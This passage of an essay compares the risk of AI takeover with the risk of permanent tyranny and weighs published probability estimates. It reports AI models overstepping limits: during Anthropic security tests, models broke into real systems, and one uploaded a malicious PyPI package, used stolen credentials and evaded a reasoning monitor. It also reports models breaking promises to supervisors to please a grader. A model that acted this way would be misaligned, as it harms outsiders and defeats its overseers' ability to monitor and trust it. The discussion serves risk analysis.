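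Mass death alone doesn't have to ruin the long-term future. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population recovered within a few hundred years. It was one of the worst disasters in history, but humanity lost almost none of its potential. A modern disaster could be harder to recover from, because most people today depend on long supply chains, while medieval villagers could feed themselves. Nobody has good evidence about what would happen if 90% of the world's people died, because nothing like it has happened in recorded history.

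Extinction is the clearest permanent loss, but it is hard to bring about deliberately. The killers would have to reach remote islands, ships at sea and people in shelters, and they would have to want everyone dead, including themselves. Most terrorists don't want this, because they want something from the survivors. A few groups have wished for the end of the world, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Easy access to expert help from AI would matter most for groups like these, which have so far lacked the skill to achieve their ambitions.

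Misuse could also cause a permanent loss without killing everyone. The survivors might be too few or too scattered to rebuild. Fear of a second attack might lead to the surveillance that Caplan worries about. Or attacks might recur until humanity fails to recover from one. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking each year and humanity recovers from 95% of them. The chance of a permanent loss is only 0.05% a year, but over a thousand years it adds up to about 39%. On these assumptions, the first disaster matters less for the distant future than whether people then find a way to stop the next one without building a tyranny.

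### Good servants and a wasted future

Suppose that people avoid manipulation and misuse, and AI does exactly what they ask. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks they will mostly ask for things for themselves, because that is how they spend money now. In 2019, the typical American household put about 3% of its spending into gifts and charity, and the rest went mainly on housing, transport and other ordinary needs. Aligned AI would in effect make people enormously richer, but people today are already many times richer than their ancestors and have not become selfless.

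Barnett doesn't expect anyone to sell AI that serves humanity as a whole, because customers will want AI that works for them, just as employers expect workers to work for them. He compares the likely result to meat-eating, since many people dislike the suffering of farm animals but not enough to change their diet. If AI systems that can suffer turn out to be more productive, people might accept their suffering too. He doesn't conclude that unaligned AI would be better, and says its preferences could be even worse.

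One reader objected that selfish wants run out, so once everyone is vastly rich, only people with large moral projects will still want more resources. Barnett thought it was unclear whether selfish wants can ever be satisfied, since people don't obviously give away a larger share of what they have than their poorer ancestors did.

A commenter on another of his essays, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, made a better version of the objection. Most people might compete for things that show status, such as land on Earth, and care little about distant computing power. The tenth of people who want to fill the universe with good lives could then buy that computing power cheaply. Because they would be trying to create value, they might produce far more of it than everyone else does as a side effect of consumption. Barnett answered that happiness counts equally whether the motive behind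 it is selfish or altruistic. This is true for each happy being, but the commenter's point was that ten billion people enjoying themselves are very few compared with the number of beings the same resources could support. Much depends on whether the generous minority could buy the computing power, which an unequal or badly governed world might prevent.

Well-meaning people could also make an enormous mistake. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth and beyond it, with little animal suffering. They argue that even this world might miss out on most of the value it could have achieved. Its people might never settle other galaxies, and if more good lives are better, that would mean losing nearly all of that value. They might treat digital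 beings as property, or they might give them full voting rights and be outvoted, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Almost everyone there could approve of their world, as most people in slave-owning societies accepted slavery.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think of a future's value as the product of several factors, so one serious flaw can spoil the whole. If five factors each reach 70% of their best possible level, the future has about 17% of the value of the best one (0.7⁵), although no single factor looks alarming.

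Many people won't call this a failure. The opposing view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism", holds that a future is mostly great if people are rich, free and living as they choose. Ordinary intuition tends to support that view. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Its writers' own intuitions strongly favour the utopia. This implies that the utopia has more than a tenth of the best future's value, whereas a view that simply adds up happy lives might give it less than a billionth.

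On the adding-up view, human control would probably end in catastrophic value failure even if it went wonderfully for everyone alive. The same standard applies to AI succession, so a successor that kept ten billion people comfortable and did nothing else of value would also fail.

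## How could AI successors leave a future without value?

An AI successor could also do much worse than keep ten billion people comfortable. It could use the resources of whole galaxies for something that matters to nobody, even if none of its builders wanted this and it had passed every test.

### How a system can learn the wrong goal

Developers shape the behaviour of modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them directly. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and small adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If two goals would produce the same behaviour during training, both would receive the same scores, and the system may end up with either one.

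Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

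A handover of power would be a new situation of this kind. A laboratory can simulate power over the world, but it can't give a system real power, score its behaviour over the next thousand years and then correct its mistakes. A system that behaved well under supervision might have learned to care about people, or it might have learned something that led to good behaviour only while supervisors were checking.

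The goal of getting a high score fits almost any training process. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for this goal in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a training run without safety training. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that seeks a high score behaves exactly like one that tries to do what its developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and articles, and trained copies of the model on them. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another was taught the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and had a strong reason to break the promise.

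Late in training, the copy with the task-obsessed grader broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy with the honest grader. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model's rate before it had seen any fake documents was close to 87%, so the documents saying that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty had little effect on the copy with the task-obsessed grader. Results were similar for harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more often, while their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. The trend was clear on some tests and weak on others.

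The effect may not appear in every model. For a course project, vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This is only one small replication, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always has this result.

The important question about a reward-seeking successor is what it would do when nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing would then tie its behaviour to what its developers intended, and that in the extreme it might try to seize the process that produces the reward. If such a system ran the world, it might devote everything to maximising its score and protecting it from interference, which would be worth about as much as making paperclips. This is speculation, because the experiment measured only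 how far a model's behaviour depends on what its grader wants. It couldn't show whether a model pursued the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. The results are fairly good evidence that training can produce a motive nobody intended, but much weaker evidence about what that motive would lead to without graders.

### Which traits does training favour?

Much of the argument about how training changes a model's character has been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common.

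These pressures resemble natural selection. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and flattery appears in 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. If training raises the share of good answers to 90%, flattery will rise from 50% to 58% of all answers, even if the grader ignores it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated this effect in a toy system by keeping the reward the same and varying how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. Traits spread if they correlated positively with quality and declined if they correlated negatively.

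*Physics of RL*, which also relies on a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works on one kind of task may be useless on the next, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps on almost all of them. If this is right, it is a problem for developers, because variety is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization. The coin-collecting agent would probably have learned its intended goal if the researchers had moved the coin around during training. But a reward-seeker might learn to do the right thing in every new situation while still seeking reward.

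Neither toy system contains anything like a moral value. They help explain how an unwanted trait could spread through a model, but they can't predict what a successor would care about.

### What the break-ins showed

Some of Anthropic's models have caused real damage while pursuing exactly the task people gave them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

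In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When the investigators reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete the task.

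In these incidents, the models gave too little weight to the interests of outsiders compared with finishing the job. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide anything, so the incidents aren't examples of an AI with strange values of its own. But if a successor made decisions this way, what happened to everyone else would depend on what its job was.

The incidents also give reason to doubt that people could test a successor adequately before a handover. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus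 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

### What a very capable system could do with a worthless goal

An agent that runs the wrong way in a video game wastes one level, but a system in control of the world's industry could use up the resources for everything people might have done with the future. If more resources always help with its goal, it has a reason to acquire as much energy, matter and computing power as possible. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would have a reason to remove forests and people even if it didn't dislike them, because it could use the land and the atoms.

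Training would probably produce goals that sound more sensible than this, but they could go just as wrong. Suppose a customer-service AI learns to want satisfied replies from customers. While it works for a company, it gets them by solving people's problems. If it controlled the world, the easiest way to get satisfied replies might be to run a tiny program that sends the same happy message over and over, and it could fill planets with copies. The AI would prefer this to a world of happy customers because it would produce more satisfied replies.

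Christiano thinks AI successors could resemble an automated PepsiCo, spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He finds this just as realistic as imagining them as children who will grow up to make strange new art, as people who expect to be proud of their AI descendants often do. He grants that the PepsiCo future might have some moral value, but he sees no obvious reason to expect it.

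An AI successor with the wrong goals would not necessarily destroy everything of value. Some goals take few resources to satisfy, and an AI whose only goal was to finish a certain calculation might leave most of the universe alone. An AI trained on human writing might also have some concern for people among its goals. If it set aside just 1% of the Milky Way for them, they would have about a billion stars, which most people would consider an excellent outcome. Someone who judges the future by its total value would still consider the other 99% of the galaxy wasted.

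The outcome could also be worse than an empty universe. Pain seems to have evolved because it helps guide behaviour. An AI indifferent to suffering might build worker systems that feel pain if this were the most efficient way to control them. How many would suffer depends on how simple a system can be and still feel pain, which nobody knows. If very simple systems can, the paperclip universe might have a value far below zero, even though the AI running it intended no cruelty.

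### Achievements with nobody to enjoy them

Successors might instead prove deep theorems, build cities around other stars and compose great symphonies, yet have no experiences at all. If value depends on conscious experience, this future would be as worthless as one full of paperclips, although an observer who judged it by its achievements would think it a great success.

Christiano points out that it is easy to confuse whether an AI is a moral patient, meaning that it can suffer or be harmed in a way that matters morally, with whether it wants things that would be good if they happened. A conscious AI might want a worthless universe, and an unconscious AI might work to fill the universe with happy people. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter more in the long run than whether it is a moral patient, because a successor's preferences would determine what happens to everything else.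 A successor without experiences would therefore be disastrous mainly if it also had no interest in creating or protecting beings that have them.

Barnett thinks consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. That suggests consciousness evolved more than once. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and computers could process information the same way.

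One of his critics replied that evolution faced constraints that engineers don't. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to make that possible. In current AI, a separate process adjusts the model during training, and the model never receives its reward in a form it could feel. The critic estimated a 20% chance that something like this is right, but admitted that the number was made up.

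No reliable test could settle before a handover whether AI successors have feelings, because an AI trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently either way. Christiano worries that developers will soon be able to optimise AI systems to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted their inner lives would look like a moral monster. But he acknowledges the opposite danger, since people have often been terrible to creatures that deserved their sympathy.

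### An economy that no longer needs people

The future could lose its value without any single AI taking charge. Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because they have earned money and the farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn some too, even if none of those suppliers cares whether this person gets coffee.

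Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complicated ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI may be able to do both. As it replaces workers, their share of income could fall towards zero, and their spending would have much less influence on what firms produce.

Several pressures encourage firms to replace people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employing people involves payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which apply to AI. Students who expect automation won't want to spend ten years preparing for a job that may disappear, and employers who expect it won't want to pay for their training. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to use AI.

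In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich through investments or government payments, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. Most economic activity might eventually consist of building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no human understands, for purposes no human shares. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains for human necessities shrink because they are no longer profitable.

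Critch has described how an automated economy could end in human extinction, a process he calls industrial dehumanization. Automated companies in mining, manufacturing, energy and transport could trade with one another and grow without any human workers or customers. Each business could do well, but together they could use up or poison things people need to survive, such as drinking water and breathable air. Critch works on AI for health care partly because it is one of the few industries, along with farming and education, whose whole purpose is to look after people.

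Competition could also remove value from the AI population. If play, art, kindness or even consciousness used resources without adding to output, AI systems without them might outgrow the rest. This argument is weaker than the one about human workers, because nobody knows whether consciousness uses extra resources. Competition may also ease. An AI with secure control of a distant galaxy could use its resources however it liked, so competition would affect which AIs got there more than what they did afterwards.

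### Might unaligned successors be worth having?

Barnett disputes an assumption behind many fears about AI succession, that an AI without human values would have worthless ones. The argument starts from total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by their total wellbeing, regardless of who has it. On this view, an AI's failure to share human preferences doesn't matter in itself. Conscious AI systems that got what they wanted would add value even if they wanted paperclips. Barnett doesn't see why a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip.

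He also thinks people set a low standard. Very few of them are total utilitarians, and many of their moral intuitions conflict with total utilitarianism. They usually want to preserve wild habitats, however much the animals there suffer, and they don't try hard to increase the number of happy beings. They often bring other conscious creatures into existence to eat them. Unaligned AI might lack some of these intuitions, and it might produce more wellbeing from the same amount of matter. Because developers will train it on human writing, it should at least share human moral concepts, so its goals are unlikely to be random.

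Barnett thinks the value of aligning AI is uncertain from a total utilitarian point of view and may be close to neutral. He still supports alignment work because it would clearly benefit people alive now.

The commenter on his essay who expected a generous minority to create more value than everyone else's consumption thought the same would be true of AI successors. Suppose that computing power used for ordinary purposes produces one unit of wellbeing, and that the same amount used to create the best possible lives produces 100. Altruists who controlled only a tenth of the computing power would still create about eleven times as much wellbeing as everyone else combined.

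Barnett replied that selfish happiness counts just as much, but this reply works for AI only if AI systems want happy lives for themselves. The commenter doubted that current training gives AI systems preferences about their own experiences, and expected them to care more about causing particular outcomes in the world.

The commenter's point about deliberate effort seems right, but it favours human control only if people are more likely than unaligned AI systems to include serious altruists. Another commenter gave an argument that they are. If there are a million possible sets of values and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, then a future that reflected all human values equally would give yours a weight of one in 1,000. An AI that drew its values at random from the full million would on average give yours a weight of one in a million. For utilitarians, the argument is that some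 humans already share their values, whereas an unaligned AI may not.

Barnett replied that the same argument applies to children, since utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago and the next generation could abandon it. The commenter accepted that people's values change, but expected to have much more in common with future humans than with AI, partly because future humans will feel pleasure, pain and empathy. He also thought most of Barnett's arguments worked equally well in reverse. AI might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, but it might just as easily lack the ones that support it.

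Some of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "unaligned". Barnett means AI that developers have deliberately shaped to be kind and useful but that still doesn't share their preferences. The commenter said he might agree that such systems would be fairly good, but he would call them a partial success at alignment. Barnett's case is most convincing for these systems and much less convincing for a system that learned to care about its score.

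Christiano also thinks that some unaligned AIs would be worth having, and in 2018 he asked which ones. He would call an AI a good successor if he preferred giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. His clearest example is a civilisation that evolves inside a detailed simulation of Earth. Its members would be strangers to us but would have come from much the same process as we did. Before releasing them, he would test whether they would give another civilisation the same chance. He uses the example to argue that good unaligned successors are possible, which would make it important to work out what separates them from bad ones, but he doesn't consider it a practical way to build AI.

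Christiano's rough guess was that if unaligned AI flourished on its own terms, this would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to align it. He thought further reflection could move that figure down to zero or above 90%. Even if people had a promising unaligned successor, he would want them to build aligned AI first, because they could then think for longer and hand over control later if they still wanted to.

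Barnett disputes that waiting is a neutral way to keep options open, because while people wait, the present generation grows old and dies and a new generation with its own values takes over. Waiting is valuable only if those later people would use the extra time to make a better choice, and Barnett expects them to use it mostly for themselves.

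## Which failure is more probable?

Published estimates are far higher for an AI catastrophe than for a permanent tyranny, but they cover different events and periods, and some assume that AI will progress quickly. The best-known estimate for a permanent tyranny is 0.3% over about a century, while several prominent researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more.

### Who has made estimates

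Few people have estimated the probability of lasting tyranny. 80,000 Hours' 2024 article *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives an estimate for roughly the next century and quotes Caplan's 2008 guess about a totalitarian world government. In August 2025, Davidson estimated the probability of a coup in the United States on *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

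There are many more estimates for AI catastrophe. Critch gave his in the 2024 post where he discussed successionism. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several others, including some from a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences and from remarks by Amodei and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

Two recent panels covered both kinds of failure. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually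 accurate predictions). An earlier contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked experts and superforecasters about human extinction.

| Event | Period | Condition | Estimate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A totalitarian regime entrenches itself indefinitely | About a century | None | 0.3% | 2024 | 80,000 Hours |
| A totalitarian world government arises and lasts 1,000 years or more | Arises within 1,000 years | None | 5% | 2008 | Caplan |
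| The same | The same | The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% | 2008 | Caplan |
| The same | The same | The number of countries falls to one | 25% | 2008 | Caplan |
| An AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | None | About 10% | 2025 | Davidson, on The Cognitive Revolution |
| Two of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian | By 2040 | Rapid AI progress | About 25% | 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
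| Centralised power causes catastrophic harm | 2025–2030 | No new safeguards; with safeguards | 18%; 11% | 2025 | Saeri and colleagues |
| Misaligned AI causes catastrophic harm | 2025–2030 | No new safeguards; with safeguards | About 17%; 9% | 2025 | Saeri and colleagues |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Slow AI progress; rapid AI progress | 2%; 10% | 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
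| AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | None | 3% (experts); 0.38% (superforecasters) | 2023 | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament |
| An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | Not stated | AI outperforms people at every task | At least 10%, according to 38% of respondents | 2023 | Survey in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
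| AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | None | 20% | 2023 | Bengio |
| Something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation | Not stated | None | 10–25% | By 2025 | Amodei |
| Humans lose control of an early advanced AI and die out | By 2050 | None | About 35% | 2024 | Critch |
| Humans gradually cede control to AI and die out | By 2050 | None (adds to the 35%) | About 50% | 2024 | Critch |

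80,000 Hours' later and broader article, *Extreme power concentration*, ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems. It gives no probability, only describing the chance as "high enough to be very concerning". The older article ranked stable totalitarianism lower, partly because it seemed so unlikely. The newer article covers any future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions, including some that could be comfortable for everyone else, so its higher ranking doesn't mean that 80,000 Hours has raised its 0.3% estimate.

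### Why the numbers don't line up

People who work on AI often swap estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction and others mean something broader. The formal surveys have a similar ambiguity.

Saeri and colleagues call a harm catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something like democracy. $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the roughly $110 trillion the world produces each year. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The experts gave all 24 risks on their list, including discrimination, more than a 5% chance of crossing the catastrophic threshold by 2030, even with sensible safeguards.

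A power grab that wrecked an economy and collapsed three years later could therefore count towards the 18% for centralised power, alongside a dictatorship that never ended. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in may belong with disasters that kill more than 100 million people. Forecasting tournaments that used a higher threshold of 800 million deaths produced much lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%.

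The death of a tenth of humanity would not be a permanent loss of most of the future, as Europe's recovery from the Black Death suggests. AI could also take permanent control while killing hardly anyone, which the Forecasting Research Institute's question would not count. Some of the 10% should probably be counted as risk under human control, since forecasters who blamed AI for most catastrophic risk argued that it is becoming involved in every route to disaster.

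Critch's 85% is the chance that humans die out. It includes futures in which our AI successors build a wonderful civilisation, but not those in which a few million people live on in a reserve while AI fills the galaxy with paperclips. If every extinction Critch fears led to flourishing successors that recovered a quarter of the lost value, as Christiano roughly guessed, the expected loss from extinction would be about 64%. Under the same forecast, the loss would be 85% at the bottom of Christiano's range, where successors recover nothing, and less than 9% at the top, where they recover more than 90%.

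Estimates that cover different periods are easier to compare. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government arises within 1,000 years and then lasts at least 1,000 more. Spread evenly over ten centuries, this is about 0.5% per century, close to the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. Spreading the risk evenly assumes that the 2050s are no more dangerous than the 2950s, whereas the argument about AI implies that the risk will peak when AI first replaces soldiers and officials. If half of Caplan's risk fell in this century, the risk this century would be about 2.5%. The estimates also cover different events. Caplan required a single world government, while 80,000 Hours counts a regime that dominates only a substantial part of the world but requires it to last indefinitely. 80,000 Hours had earlier summarised Caplan's estimate as a 5% risk of "perpetual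 totalitarianism", although he specified only 1,000 years.

Davidson expects the danger to pass, so his estimate of a 10% risk over 30 years doesn't imply a risk of about 30% over a century. He thinks that once AI runs much of the government and the army, it could protect the balance of power more reliably than people do now, so that nobody could stage a coup unless most people wanted it.

His figure also covers only the first stage of a permanent tyranny. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. An argument that it leads to either must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. If one in five American coups of this kind led to permanent rule over much of the world, Davidson's 10% would imply a 2% risk within 30 years from the United States alone,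 several times what 80,000 Hours estimated for all countries combined over a century. The one-in-five figure is invented, and there seems to be no published estimate to use in its place.

### How the tyranny estimate is built

80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses:

1. There is a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes permanent rule technically possible.
2. If it does, there is a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use it that way.
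3. If someone tries, there is a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule.

The product is 0.3125%, or 1 in 320, which the article rounds to 0.3% and "about 1 in 330". The third guess lowers the product the most. Even if the other two were 100%, the product would be only 5%.

80,000 Hours chose a low number for the third step because a would-be eternal dictator has to solve hard technical problems, defeat fierce resistance and prevent every later social or technical change that might weaken his control. It also expects the rest of the world to fight back because the outcome would be so awful. The 0.3% estimate therefore already assumes that people will make a great deal of effort to prevent it.

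David Althaus, who has written about the danger of malevolent leaders, said he might disagree with this reliance on other countries. He thought a totalitarian regime was considerably more likely to control a significant part of humanity's future than the article suggests, though he said he hadn't thought much about it.

The 5% estimate may also be too low because it makes no explicit allowance for repeated attempts. If five leaders tried and each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 23%, which would raise the total to 1.4%. The third step also requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a ruler may not need if he only wants to keep his own country. 80,000 Hours lists the permanent loss of one large country as a separate route to stable totalitarianism, and a nuclear-armed state might sustain such a regime without dominating other countries.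 Most of humanity's future might survive that, though, so a higher probability would come with a smaller loss.

History gives some support for the low number. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Soviets ruled Russia for 74. North Korea's ruling family had lasted 76 years when the article appeared. No oppressive regime has kept itself unchanged for much more than a century. But all of these regimes needed soldiers and officials, and the case for worrying about AI is that future regimes won't need them.

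The estimates for the first two steps look more dated. AI now leads a quarter of the research and development at one of the top companies, so a 25% chance that it ever makes permanent rule technically possible seems too low. Raising that estimate to 80% brings the total to 1%. The world also has many autocrats, most of whom would like to stay in power. Raising the second estimate to 80% as well for that reason brings the total to 3.2%.

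Caplan's estimate depends instead on the number of independent countries. His probability is 0.1% if that number doesn't fall in the next thousand years and 25% if it falls to one. Together with his overall 5%, these figures imply that he gave a single world government less than a one in five chance. He also considered cheap genetic screening for personality, which would lower his estimate to 3% if parents stayed free to choose and raise it to 10% under extensive government regulation.

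Davidson based his 10% estimate partly on politics. He put the risk of a coup in the United States at about 2% from existing political trends, ignoring AI. He raised that figure because he expected AI to improve quickly, the government showed no interest in regulating AI companies, and the country was struggling to restrain its president. He gave no figure for the next five years but wouldn't rule out a coup in that time, because AI research might be automated within three years and a few people might control superintelligent AI a year later.

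### How the AI estimates are built

Most estimates of the risk under AI succession don't include the reasoning behind them. The usual argument has four steps: someone builds AI capable of taking control, it has goals that people didn't intend, it gains control despite the safeguards, and it leaves little of value. The 2023 survey assumed the first step, since it asked what would happen once AI outperforms people at every task.

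Much of the disagreement comes from the second step, the difficulty of alignment. In an example with invented numbers, two people both give the first step a 90% chance and each of the last two a 50% chance. If one of them thinks there is a 10% chance that developers get alignment wrong, that person would estimate the total risk at about 2%. If the other puts that chance at 80%, the estimate would be 18%.

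Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts considered it implausible within several years, some considered it likely, and some saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The Consensus recommends estimating the chance that each of the most promising methods of controlling AI would succeed, which would at least show which step people disagree about. The experiments on reward-seeking and the break-ins during security tests show that training can go wrong, but nobody can use them to estimate the probability that it will go wrong in the system that matters.

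Estimates of the risk also depend on how fast AI progresses. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance of a mass-death AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. If AI were still only a capable assistant by then, the median was 2%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

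Critch's estimate is the exception, because most of it doesn't depend on alignment. He gives a 35% chance that humans lose control of an early advanced AI and die out, and a further 50% chance that they keep control of the first systems but go extinct as automated industries outgrow them. This implies that even if people keep control of the first systems, the chance of extinction is about three quarters. One reader objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, so the harder problem would be getting them to notice in time, and AI could help with that. This is a good reason to doubt the 50%, though a weaker one if the power has already moved to companies that no longer need those people.

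Davidson also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that hidden loyalties are technically more plausible than AI that secretly develops its own agenda, because a skilled person would be working to plant and conceal the loyalty. If a hidden agenda can arise by accident, then someone can surely create one on purpose. That seems right about what is possible, but it doesn't settle which failure is more probable, because a planted loyalty requires someone who wants to seize power and has the right access, whereas any developer could create a hidden agenda by mistake.

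### Does the gap reflect the world or the attention?

The 0.3% estimate has changed a lot. Althaus reported that the 80,000 Hours article put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. The article now gives 1 in 330, about ninety times higher. 80,000 Hours says it updated the article after feedback and could easily change its views again because so little has been written on the subject.

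In 2024 it knew of nobody whose work focused entirely on stable totalitarianism. By the time of its newer article, a few dozen people were working on AI-enabled concentration of power, and the only public grant round it knew of, as of September 2025, was worth $4 million. The estimate came from one article, and a few comments changed it ninetyfold, so it is poor evidence that the risk is small.

When a single survey covered both risks, the gap nearly disappeared. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave centralised power an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and misaligned AI about 17%, a difference well within the margin of error. With safeguards, the figures were 11% and 9%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. However, experts rated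 only the risks they knew about, so partly different groups rated the two risks, and each group may worry most about its own subject.

Attention to a risk can also raise estimates of it. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The high estimates on the AI side may partly reflect who chose to study the subject.

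The historical record helps less than it seems to. The long history of tyranny leaves little doubt that people will keep trying to dominate others and will sometimes get a long way. The Mongols controlled about 30% of the world's people at their peak, and communist regimes governed about a third in the mid-1980s. But the comparison here is between AI takeover and permanent tyranny, and neither has ever happened. If twenty totalitarian regimes had come and gone, an old rule of thumb for events that have never happened, 1/(n + 2) after n trials, would give the next one a 4.5% chance of lasting forever. This is close to the 5% in the 80,000 Hours calculation, but the rule assumes that the next regime will resemble the earlier ones, and AI puts that in doubt.

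The AI failure still looks more probable, though the gap is much smaller than in the headline numbers. Updating the first two steps of the 80,000 Hours calculation puts the chance of a permanent tyranny this century at roughly 1% to 3%, and higher if several leaders try. Many researchers would put the chance of a ruinous AI takeover at 10% or above, and even the tournament's experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction alone at 3%. The tyranny figure also leaves out manipulated values, misuse and a rich but wasted future, which have no comparable estimates.

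The order could easily reverse for someone who expects developers to get alignment right. With a 10% chance of misalignment, the invented chain above gives about 2%, which is inside the range for tyranny. Obedient AI would also be more useful to a tyrant. A tyranny that eventually falls is more likely than either permanent failure. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid, but the institute did not ask them how long that would last.

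## Do the two risks rise and fall together?

The estimates for tyranny and for AI takeover come from separate calculations, but most changes in how people build and use AI affect both risks. A reckless race between companies makes both disasters more likely. Better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but gives a would-be dictator a more reliable tool.

### How obedient AI shifts the danger

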